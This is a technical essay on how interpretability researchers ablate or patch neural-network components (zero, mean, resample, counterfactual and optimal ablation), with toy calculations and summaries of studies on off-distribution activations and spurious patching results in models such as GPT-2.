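Suppose a component outputs μ + U + V, where U depends on the template and V on the names, and the two vary independently with variances u² and v². Suppose also that later layers add this output to a total. Resampling changes both U and V, so the mean squared error is 2u² + 2v². A counterfactual prompt with the same template and fresh names changes only V, so the error is 2v². A head whose output depends mostly on the template would therefore score high under resampling and near zero under counterfactual ablation.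 The counterfactual score is the useful one for studying how the model chooses between names.

For this reason, Miller and colleagues argue that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

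Li and Janson raise two problems with counterfactuals. Someone has to invent π for every task, and the two prompts usually need to match token for token at all but a few positions. This is easy for templates and may be impossible for a broad behaviour such as writing coherent prose. Also, A(π(x)) depends on x, so the ablation is only partial and the activation may still contain something useful for the task. Averaging over many counterfactual inputs, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this dependence. (If the averages are taken separately for each template, however, the value still reveals the template.)

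Terminology is inconsistent, so two papers that both report "resample ablation" may have run different experiments. Miller and colleagues use the term for any patching from another input, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for patching from a paired counterfactual.

### Gaussian noise

Methods that use noise apply it in different ways. Li and Janson's formula adds it to the component's own activation. According to Miller and colleagues, Meng and colleagues (2022) added it to the embeddings of the input tokens, which disturbs everything downstream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* replaces the activation with a random vector whose coordinates each have the same mean and spread as in the head's normal output. This is a total ablation, whereas adding noise leaves some of the original value.

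The strength of added noise is arbitrary. If later layers add A's output to a total, noise with variance τ² causes a mean squared error of τ², whatever A normally outputs, so a component that never varies gets the same score as one that tracks the input closely. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* points out that the noise may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise.

### The case for resampling

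*Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, also contains the fullest argument for resampling. It proposes a way to test explanations of a network's behaviour. A researcher first states the explanation as a diagram of which components compute what. In one example, each input has three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, B checks the same for the second, D checks whether at least one of these is true, and C is irrelevant.

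If the hypothesis is right, then when we run the model on (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can replace C's activation with its activation on any input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, choosing the other inputs at random, and compares the resulting loss with the original. A large change counts against the hypothesis. Resample ablation of a single component is the special case in which the hypothesis claims only that the component does not matter.

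Redwood Research thinks that when researchers say a component "does not matter" for a behaviour, they usually mean that the behaviour doesn't depend on which of the component's values goes with which input. It may still depend on the kinds of values the component produces. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the distribution of values and breaks only their connection to the input. A stronger claim would be that nothing uses the component's output. We could test that by replacing the output with an enormous number, but doing so would wreck nearly any model.

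Redwood Research objects to zero and mean ablation because these methods can put the model in unfamiliar states for no principled reason, can change measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that later computation may need. To illustrate the second problem, suppose replacing a component's activation with its mean happens to raise a model's numerical predictions. The component will then look useful on data where the predictions were already too high and harmful on data where they were too low, regardless of what information it carries.

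Li and Janson see a different problem, which resampling does not avoid. They distinguish deletion, where the model loses information about x, from spoofing, where the new value supplies false information. In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If we could delete the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

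I think much of the disagreement between Redwood Research and Li and Janson comes from a difference in purpose. Redwood Research wants to know whether a claim of unimportance is true. The infinite loss does no harm there, because the claim in this example is false and resampling correctly rejects it. But an infinite loss is useless to Li and Janson, who want to measure how important a component is. Even as a test, resampling can fail to reject a false hypothesis when errors cancel across the dataset, according to *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*.

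### Three toy cases

The cases below are invented for illustration. Each number is the mean squared difference between the model's original output and its output after we ablate one component. In the resampling column, we draw a new replacement activation for each input.

| Case | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output added to a total: component A (μ = 5, σ = 1) | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| 1. Output added to a total: component B (μ = 0, σ = 3) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
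| 2. Activation is +1 or −1, and only its size is used | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Two components always equal, at +1 or −1, and multiplied together | 1 | 1 | 2 |

**Case 1.** Component A has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model adds its output to a total. If we replace the output with a constant c, the error is

E[(A(X) − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

The error is μ² + σ² when c = 0 and σ² when c = μ. The mean is therefore the best constant in this case, and Li and Janson show that, under squared error, this holds for any model that uses the component linearly. Resampling replaces A(X) with an independent value that has the same mean and variance, so the variances add and the error is 2σ².

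Component A outputs roughly 5 whatever the input, while B's output varies a lot. Zero ablation ranks A far above B because most of A's score is the 25 that comes from its constant part. Mean ablation and resampling both rank B above A. They always agree on the order in a linear case like this one because resampling doubles every mean-ablation score.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) measure how much more squared error results from swapping in an activation from another prompt than from zeroing. They divide both errors by twice the variance of the model's output. Before that division, the difference in our linear case is 2σ² − (μ² + σ²) = σ² − μ², which is −24 for A and 9 for B. A positive difference means that wrong content does more harm than no content, and Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that the component transports information about the task. A negative difference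 suggests that later computation depends mainly on the component being present.

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, for example, has a positive difference on factual prompts. When Guo and colleagues replaced its output at the end of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Over all the factual prompts, swapping had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing. In the linear case with random draws, this ratio is 2σ² / (μ² + σ²), which can't exceed 2. Guo and colleagues also chose prompts of similar difficulty for their swaps, which would normally make the effect smaller. So unless the excess is due to sampling error, the later layers probably use this layer's output nonlinearly.

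**Case 2.** The activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model uses only its absolute value, so the normal result is always 1. The mean is 0, a value the component never produces. Zero and mean ablation therefore both change the result to 0, an error of 1. Resampling replaces the activation with +1 or −1, so the result stays at 1.

Resampling gives the right answer to Redwood Research's question, because the component's value carries no useful information about the input. A constant of +1 would also leave the output unchanged, so the problem is the choice of constant (optimal ablation searches for a better one). Matching the mean and variance is not enough either. Replacing the activation with a normally distributed value with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an average error of about 0.40, because the size of that value is usually not 1.

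**Case 3.** Two components always have the same value, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them, so the normal product is always 1. Replacing one of them with zero, which is also its mean, makes the product 0, for a squared error of 1. Resampling one of them leaves the product at 1 half the time and changes it to −1 half the time, so the squared error is 0 or 4 and averages 2.

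Resampling is the worst of the three here because, although each value it writes in is normal for that component, the combination never occurs in the original model. If we resampled both components from the same other input, their values would agree again and the error would be 0. So anyone who resamples several components has to decide whether to draw their values from the same input. Causal scrubbing takes all the supposedly unimportant inputs to a given component from the same random example, which preserves such relationships among them.

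### Matching the replacements to image baselines

Most of these replacements are older than mechanistic interpretability. Li and Janson trace zeros, means and Gaussian noise to earlier work that removed pixels or words from a model's input. They trace resampling further back, to uniform random draws in Sobol's work on sensitivity analysis in 1993 and to draws from the data itself in Breiman's work in 2001. The correspondence with the baselines used in feature attribution is roughly this:

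| Replacement for an activation | Nearest image baseline | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Black image | The number 0 stands for missing information |
| Mean at each position | Mean image | Each position or pixel gets its own average over the data |
| Mean pooled over positions | Single mean colour | Every position or pixel gets the same average |
| Resample | Expected gradients | Values come from random real inputs, and the results are averaged |
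| Added Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise baseline | The original remains underneath the noise |
| Counterfactual | No standard equivalent; a blurred copy is closest | Part of the original information remains |

Expected gradients averages signed differences, so in a linear model it gives the same attributions as a mean-image baseline. Resampling would likewise agree with mean ablation if we averaged a signed measure such as the logit difference. The first toy case used squared error, which prevents the differences from cancelling, so resampling scored twice as high as mean ablation.

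Blurring averages neighbouring pixels within one picture, while mean ablation averages a component's values over many inputs. A blurred photograph of a killer whale still has a large dark shape in the right place, and a classifier might well recognise it. Blurring is a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition, because the replacement depends on the input. In this respect it is closer to counterfactual ablation or added noise than to mean ablation. However, it gives the researcher less control than a counterfactual, because it removes fine detail whether or not that detail is relevant to the question. The maximum-distance baseline depends on the input more strongly, since each new pixel value is computed from the old one, and none of the usual replacements for activations works that way.

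## When a replacement puts the network in a state it never reaches naturally

An off-distribution activation is an internal state unlike those that natural inputs produce. Even a replacement value from another real input can create one. For example, if two components always agree on natural inputs, replacing the value of only one can make them disagree.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

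Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for an activation with two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and build a patched activation from the first coordinate of c + u and the second coordinate of c + v. It lies at (u₁, v₂) from the centre, so its squared distance from the centre is u₁² + v₂². If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points are on the edge of the disc, and the patched one is at a distance of

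√(r² + r²) = r√2,

which is about 41% farther out than any natural activation.

If the natural activations cover the disc evenly, swapping between a random pair gives a patched point outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or only about 9%. The proof shows only that trying enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside the disc.

For any number of coordinates, if no swap leaves the set of natural activations, then the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. To see why, let t₁ to t_d be any such combination. Some natural activation has t₁ as its first coordinate. We can copy in t₂ from another natural activation, then t₃ from a third, and so on. Each copy is a swap, so every result stays in the set, including the final combination. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be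 a box with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps can therefore leave a set shaped like a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box.

Correlation between coordinates makes the problem worse. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the natural spread in each direction. For two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 2 for natural activations. Replacing one coordinate with an independent draw from its own distribution raises the average to 2/(1 − ρ²), or about 10.5 when ρ = 0.9.

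### How far real interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues looked for such shifts in three methods that interpretability researchers use. Mean-difference patching takes the difference between the average activations in two conditions and adds it to an activation from one condition, to make the model behave as if it were in the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, and the rebuilt version replaces the original. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace of the activations, often a single direction. It chooses the subspace so that swapping only that part of an activation between two runs changes the answer in the expected way.

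| Method | Model | Layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25 | 2,000 activations |
| DAS (a variant that also learns the subspace's size) | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama | As in the study that introduced it | 1,000 activations |

Grant and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each altered activation and its natural counterpart. They also measured the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. All three methods exceeded the baseline, which came from comparing natural activations with other natural activations. Under mean-difference patching, layer 10 had the smallest earth mover's distance of any layer, so the example is not a worst case,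 at least in that comparison. Grant and colleagues state that the measurements do not make the methods invalid.

They also tested whether smaller shifts give better results. On artificial data with ten classes, they trained DAS first with the usual loss, based on its effect on the answers, and then with one that pulls each altered activation towards the average natural activation with the intended values. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and both versions changed the answers as intended more than 99% of the time. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance was associated with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set (slope −0.34, R² = 0.73). At that slope, though, an increase from 0.007 to 0.032 corresponds to a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

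### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution activation does not always lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if, as here, it has no effect on later computation. In their example, two quantities vary together, and later layers use only the sign of one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this quantity is 4 when the other is high and 1 when the other is low. Replacing the 4 with 1 while the other stays high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but 1 and 4 are both positive, so the output stays the same.

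Divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that shows how. Four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feed three hidden units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit assigns an input to class A if its three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average A activation minus the average B activation. The last row of the table is an addition to the original example.

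| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A₁ and A₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

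Both patched activations now count as class A, so judged by its results the patch works every time. However, the scores alone do not show which units produced them. The score for patched B₁ comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero on every natural activation, while patched B₂ gets its score from unit 1, which the circuit also uses to recognise A₁.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, which consists of the natural A activations and everything between them. The score then drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the patch worked only because of divergence. This is weak confirmation, because both patched activations project onto the average of A₁ and A₂, which the circuit does not recognise as class A either. The projection therefore also cancels the patch that worked through unit 1. An average of natural activations can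 be a state that the network never reaches, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

A pathway can also have no effect on the classification until the context changes. An extension of the example adds a third class, C, whose logit is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. The network classifies patched B₁ as C when the context value exceeds 0.75, but it classifies natural activations as C only when the value exceeds 1.25. Testing the patch only at context values below 0.75 would not reveal the problem. Grant and colleagues accept that ruling this out would mean testing every possible context, which nobody can do.

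Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Patched B₁ is good evidence that adding a certain vector makes the circuit output A, but it is no evidence that the circuit normally recognises A by this route. Even a vector with Wv = 0 can mislead someone who studies individual weights, because the separate products inside Wv may be large and cancel out. Whether ablation misleads also depends on its purpose. When García-Carrasco and colleagues delete heads to shrink a model, zeroing produces exactly the states in which the smaller model will run. The same states can mislead a researcher who wants to know what the heads contributed to the original model.

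### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already warned that swapping activations along a chosen direction can succeed through a pathway that is normally dormant. Its simplest example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x. The output is 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3, which equals x. H1 varies with x but has a weight of 0, and H2 has a weight of 2 but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from H3.

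Now we run the network on x = 1 and replace the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between H1 and H2, with its value from x = 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the direction carried x. But H3 is unchanged, and the whole change in the output came through H2, which is zero on every natural input.

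Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by splitting a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then swapping activations along only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they conclude that the original success was an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to H3 itself, which everyone agrees is the genuine route. The used part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the test condemns the correct answer. The same calculation for the diagonal direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so the test rates the spurious direction as the better of the two. (Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the parts to length 1,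 and that this makes matters worse. In this network it actually restores the full effect for both directions, so the test then flags neither.)

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Natural inputs cause variation in whatever directions the earlier layers happen to write to, and there is no reason the next layer should use all of them. They also think the evidence from real models is weak. In GPT-2's MLP layers, the learned directions changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases on the two-name task, which they take as a failure to find anything. The measure that Makelov and colleagues preferred, the relative fall in the logit difference, reached 46.7% there because it can be large without changing any answers. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it could succeed without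 capturing anything general.

The criticisms of the test and of the experiments seem right, but they don't refute the diagonal example. Researchers can learn nothing about how the network normally computes x from a swap that works only by making H2 nonzero. It is hard to measure how often this happens in trained networks, because nobody knows which successes in a real network are genuine.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

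In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) dealt with this by planting silent pathways in real models. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was subject–verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are" instead of "is". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that".

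Each configuration with pathways has 24 planted units in one MLP layer, downstream of the activation that the researchers patch. A unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x̃ − b),

where x̃ is the layer's input at the last token and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · x̃ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes x̃ past the threshold switches the unit on, and an overshoot of one natural standard deviation shifts the logit difference between the two answers by about 3. Half of the directions are ones along which natural inputs vary a lot, so that a patch can reach the pathway just by going too far. The other half are directions that natural inputs barely use.

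There are four kinds of pathway. Silent pathways write directly to the output. Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64. In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they know which interventions depended on them. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. They tested whether detectors could pick these out from all successful interventions. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range of average scores over the four models and two tasks.

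| Detector | Silent, hijacking and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later layers onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The two distances are measured at the patched site. The distance to the nearest natural activation often did worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen offer the plausible explanation that a small, ordinary-looking change can tip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push. The same distance did better, at 0.53–0.84, when they used it to identify which of all the interventions,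 including failures, owed most of their effect to a planted pathway, but researchers draw conclusions from the successes.

Distance at the patched site also doesn't distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. In a smaller artificial network, when Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, the site distances also flagged 93–100% of the changes that had no effect on later layers, whereas clamping flagged none. This is a reason for caution about the test in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patches by their Mahalanobis distance at the patched site and treats a distant patch as pernicious if it also has a large effect. A genuinely successful patch can easily meet both conditions.

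Clamping tests how the rest of the network responds to the patched activation. Liu and Chen first record the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs that end in the same answer, excluding the top and bottom 0.1% of values. They then repeat the intervention, keeping every neuron within its range, layer by layer. The detector's score is the drop in the logit difference, divided by the typical size of that difference on natural prompts. A large drop means that the answer depended on activity outside these ranges.

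The small circuit of Grant and colleagues shows why clamping can work. Unit 3 is always zero for natural class A inputs, so clamping sets it to zero, and the score of patched B₁ falls to zero. Unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25, so patched B₂ keeps its score of 0.25. Clamping therefore separates two patches that projection onto the convex hull treated alike.

Some of clamping's success follows from the benchmark's design. Liu and Chen defined the right answer as the result of switching the pathways off. Silent pathways have a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping them does almost the same thing, and Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. In-range pathways are the harder test because no single neuron leaves its range. Clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 on them in the three larger models. First projecting each later layer onto nearby natural activations raised this to 0.73–0.85 on both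 Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, but the score was close to chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

The benchmark also gives some support to Makelov and colleagues' original warning. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through the planted units. On the agreement task, this share was below 8% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Optimising for any direction that changes the answer will evidently lead to a planted shortcut if it is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

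### How often this happens in unmodified models

Tests with planted pathways can't measure how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the same four models without any planted units. They counted the successful interventions that lost more than a typical natural logit difference under clamping. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes by patching, mean-difference patching or DAS lost that much. For full patches, which copy the entire residual stream at one position from another run, the figure was 0.0% in every model.

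DAS produced more suspicious results when Liu and Chen stopped it from using the direction it would normally find and the one or four directions of greatest natural variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task then failed the test (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% on the pronoun task. All of these cases came from patches at the last token. Liu and Chen call them only candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

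The same restriction did not have this effect in Pythia-6.9B. With one direction of variation excluded, DAS still succeeded in 24–33% of cases, and none of its 2,232 successes failed the test. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information is spread over many directions, so a swap can still work by transferring that information when a few directions are excluded.

Liu and Chen tested the same threshold in models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that involved in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. The low figures therefore mean that ordinary patches on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons outside their natural ranges. The patches may still depend on unusual combinations of activations, or on unusual behaviour in attention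 heads.

### Interaction effects

A patch combines one component from one run with everything else from another, and this can distort the measured effect even if no dormant pathway exists. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out by how much. Let M be the component, and let Y(x, m) be the output measure when the rest of the model runs on input x and M has the value m. Call the clean input a and the other input a′. A researcher can patch in two directions:

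- Into the clean run: E₁ = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Into the other run: E₂ = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Both look like the effect of changing M from M(a′) to M(a). Their difference, E₁ − E₂, is the interaction, meaning the extent to which M's effect depends on the state of everything else. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

|E₁ − E₂| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K,

where δ_M is the difference in the component's output between the two runs, δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses it, and K is the greatest curvature of the output function over the region that the two runs and their two mixtures span. The bound grows with the distance between the runs. If the function is flat in this region, the interaction is zero at any distance.

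Suppose the two multiplied components from the toy case are both 1 in the clean run and both −1 in the other. Their product is 1 in each run, and patching one component changes it to −1. Then E₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and E₂ = −1 − 1 = −2, so the sign of the component's effect depends on the direction of the patch. The interaction is 4, which equals the bound, since each difference is 2 and the curvature is 1.

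In GPT-2 small, patching into the clean run and patching into the other run ranked the attention heads almost identically when the two prompts were similar. The rank correlation was 0.996 for agreement prompts that differ in one word, and 0.919 for two-name prompts with the names swapped. It fell to 0.509 when the second prompt had three unrelated names, and to 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 medium. Patching head 9.9, the name-copying head, had an effect of 0.29 on the logit difference in the clean run and 2.58 in the run with unrelated names. The effect is smaller in the clean run because other parts of the model already favour the right name there.

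Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting an interaction as information about how components depend on each other, since it is not necessarily an error. Some heads that detect the repeated name matter almost only through interactions, so a low score from patching in a single direction does not show that a head is unimportant. Models compiled from programs would make a poor test of this, because the interaction was effectively zero in 99 of 129 such models.

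### What carries over to zero, mean and resample ablation

Most of this evidence concerns patching and subspace methods. Neither Liu and Chen nor Grant and colleagues tested zero, mean or resample ablation. Ablation also differs in purpose from patching, which usually aims to produce a particular answer and risks doing so through the wrong mechanism. Ablation measures damage, and the risk is that some of it comes from unusual activity in later layers instead of from the missing information.

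The coordinate proof applies directly to resampling. Concatenating the outputs of all the heads in a layer gives one long vector, and resampling one head replaces one block of that vector with values from another input. By the same argument, this is safe for every pair of inputs only if the heads' outputs can occur in any combination. The reassuring 0.0% for full patches does not transfer as easily to resampling one head, because a full patch replaces the whole residual stream at a position and so keeps its parts consistent with one another.

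Zero and mean ablation can insert a value that the component never produces, as in the earlier toy cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input a′ produces the average activation, so the interaction formula does not apply to mean ablation in its usual form. But curvature in later layers still affects the result, as it did when the small circuit failed to recognise the average of two class A activations.

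Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows a distortion that all three ablations share. A network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and its decision depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. Take just two inputs, P = (1, 1, 1, 1) with y = 1, and Q = (3, 3, −1, −1) with y = −1, and ablate h₂:

| Value written for h₂ | y on P (normally 1) | y on Q (normally −1) |
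|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 |
| Mean, which is 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the other input | −1 | 1 |

Replacing h₂ alone with zero flips the decision on Q, replacing it with its mean leaves both inputs undecided, and replacing it with its value from the other input flips both decisions. Yet h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing to y on any natural input, and replacing both with zeros, their means or values from the same other input would leave y unchanged. Grant and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common in trained networks. Where cancellation is approximate, the score for h₂ correctly shows that something has to cancel h₁, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as a sign that h₂ carries information about the decision.

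## Optimal ablation: choosing the value that does least damage

When a researcher zeroes, averages or resamples a component, the measured damage combines the effect of losing the component's information with the effect of the replacement value itself. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimize the second effect. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. To answer this, they consider all total ablations, meaning those whose replacement values carry no information about the input, and choose the one that leaves the model performing best.

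Suppose two ablations each remove all of a component's information, but one raises the loss by 0.1 and the other by 0.5. The extra 0.4 can't come from the missing information, because both models lack it.

### Deletion and spoofing

Deletion, the loss of information about the input, is the same for every total ablation. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value supplies false information, and it takes two forms. The value may make the model treat the input as a different one, as when resampling made a name-copying head promote "Bob". Or it may contradict the information in other components, so that later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training and their activations become incoherent.

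The distinction between deletion and spoofing is separate from the one between natural and off-distribution activations. An ablation that makes the model treat one input as another is spoofing, even if every internal state is natural. Harmless divergence moves the activation off-distribution without causing any spoofing.

### The optimal constant

Optimal ablation writes the same value, a*, on every input:

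a* = argmin_a E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

L is the loss that compares the ablated model's output with the full model's, usually the KL divergence, and E averages over the task's prompts. So a* is the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's on average.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller ablation loss gap. The proof takes four steps:

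1. Write g(a) for the average loss when we write the constant a on every input. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a.
2. Any total ablation draws its value from some distribution without regard to the input. In zero and mean ablation, the distribution is a single point. In resampling, it is the distribution of the component's own activations.
3. Consider only the runs in which the draw happens to be a. Since the draw is independent of the input, these runs contain the usual mix of inputs, and their average loss is g(a).
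4. The overall loss is therefore an average of g(a) over the draws. None of these numbers is below g(a*), so their average isn't either.

Step 3 fails for counterfactual ablation, where the value depends on the input. A counterfactual gap can therefore be smaller than the optimal one.

So if zeroing, averaging or resampling gives a larger gap than a*, the excess is entirely spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. They acknowledge that the optimal gap may still contain some spoofing, because every available value may give later layers some information. In their classifier with two inputs and two labels, a* reduces the loss to ln 2 if some value of the component makes the classifier assign each label a probability of 0.5. If every value makes it assign one label a probability of 1, the loss is infinite whichever value we use.

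There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson search for it with stochastic gradient descent, starting from the component's mean over the task's prompts. They compute the loss on a small batch of prompts, move the constant slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat, with the model's weights frozen. The search may stop short of the true minimum, so a measured optimal gap is at best an upper bound on the real one. For attention heads, they fit the constant in the head's 64-dimensional internal space instead of the 768-dimensional residual stream, because otherwise the constant could include directions that the head can never write to.

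### The toy cases again

The three toy cases from the comparison of replacements have exact answers under squared error:

| Case | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Component A, added to a total | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1. Component B, added to a total | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Only the activation's size matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| 3. Two equal components, multiplied | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

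In case 1 the best constant is the mean. In case 2 optimal ablation matches resampling, and it does so with a constant.

In Case 3, spoofing remains even with the optimal constant. If we replace one of the two components with a constant c, the product becomes c or −c with equal probability, and the average squared error is c² + 1. This is smallest at c = 0, where the error is 1. Yet the original product is 1 on every input, so the model needs no information about the input to produce it. Fitting constants for both components together removes the error, since any pair whose product is 1 reproduces the original. Replacing both with zeros or their means would still give an error of 1.

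### Results on the two-name prompts

Li and Janson measured the gap for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts that name two people. For the median component, the middle column below shows the gap from optimal ablation as a percentage of the gap from each method.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
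|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap are spoofing.

They compare the rankings with counterfactual ablation because they regard it as the best earlier attempt to isolate deletion. The paired prompts share most of their tokens, so the new value rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. But counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, because its deletion is only partial and it can spoof. In one of their sample pairs, the first prompt is about Alice and Bob, and Alice gives something away. The second is about Charlie and David, and Charlie gives something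 away. The correct answer to the second prompt is "David", and a name-copying head would promote it.

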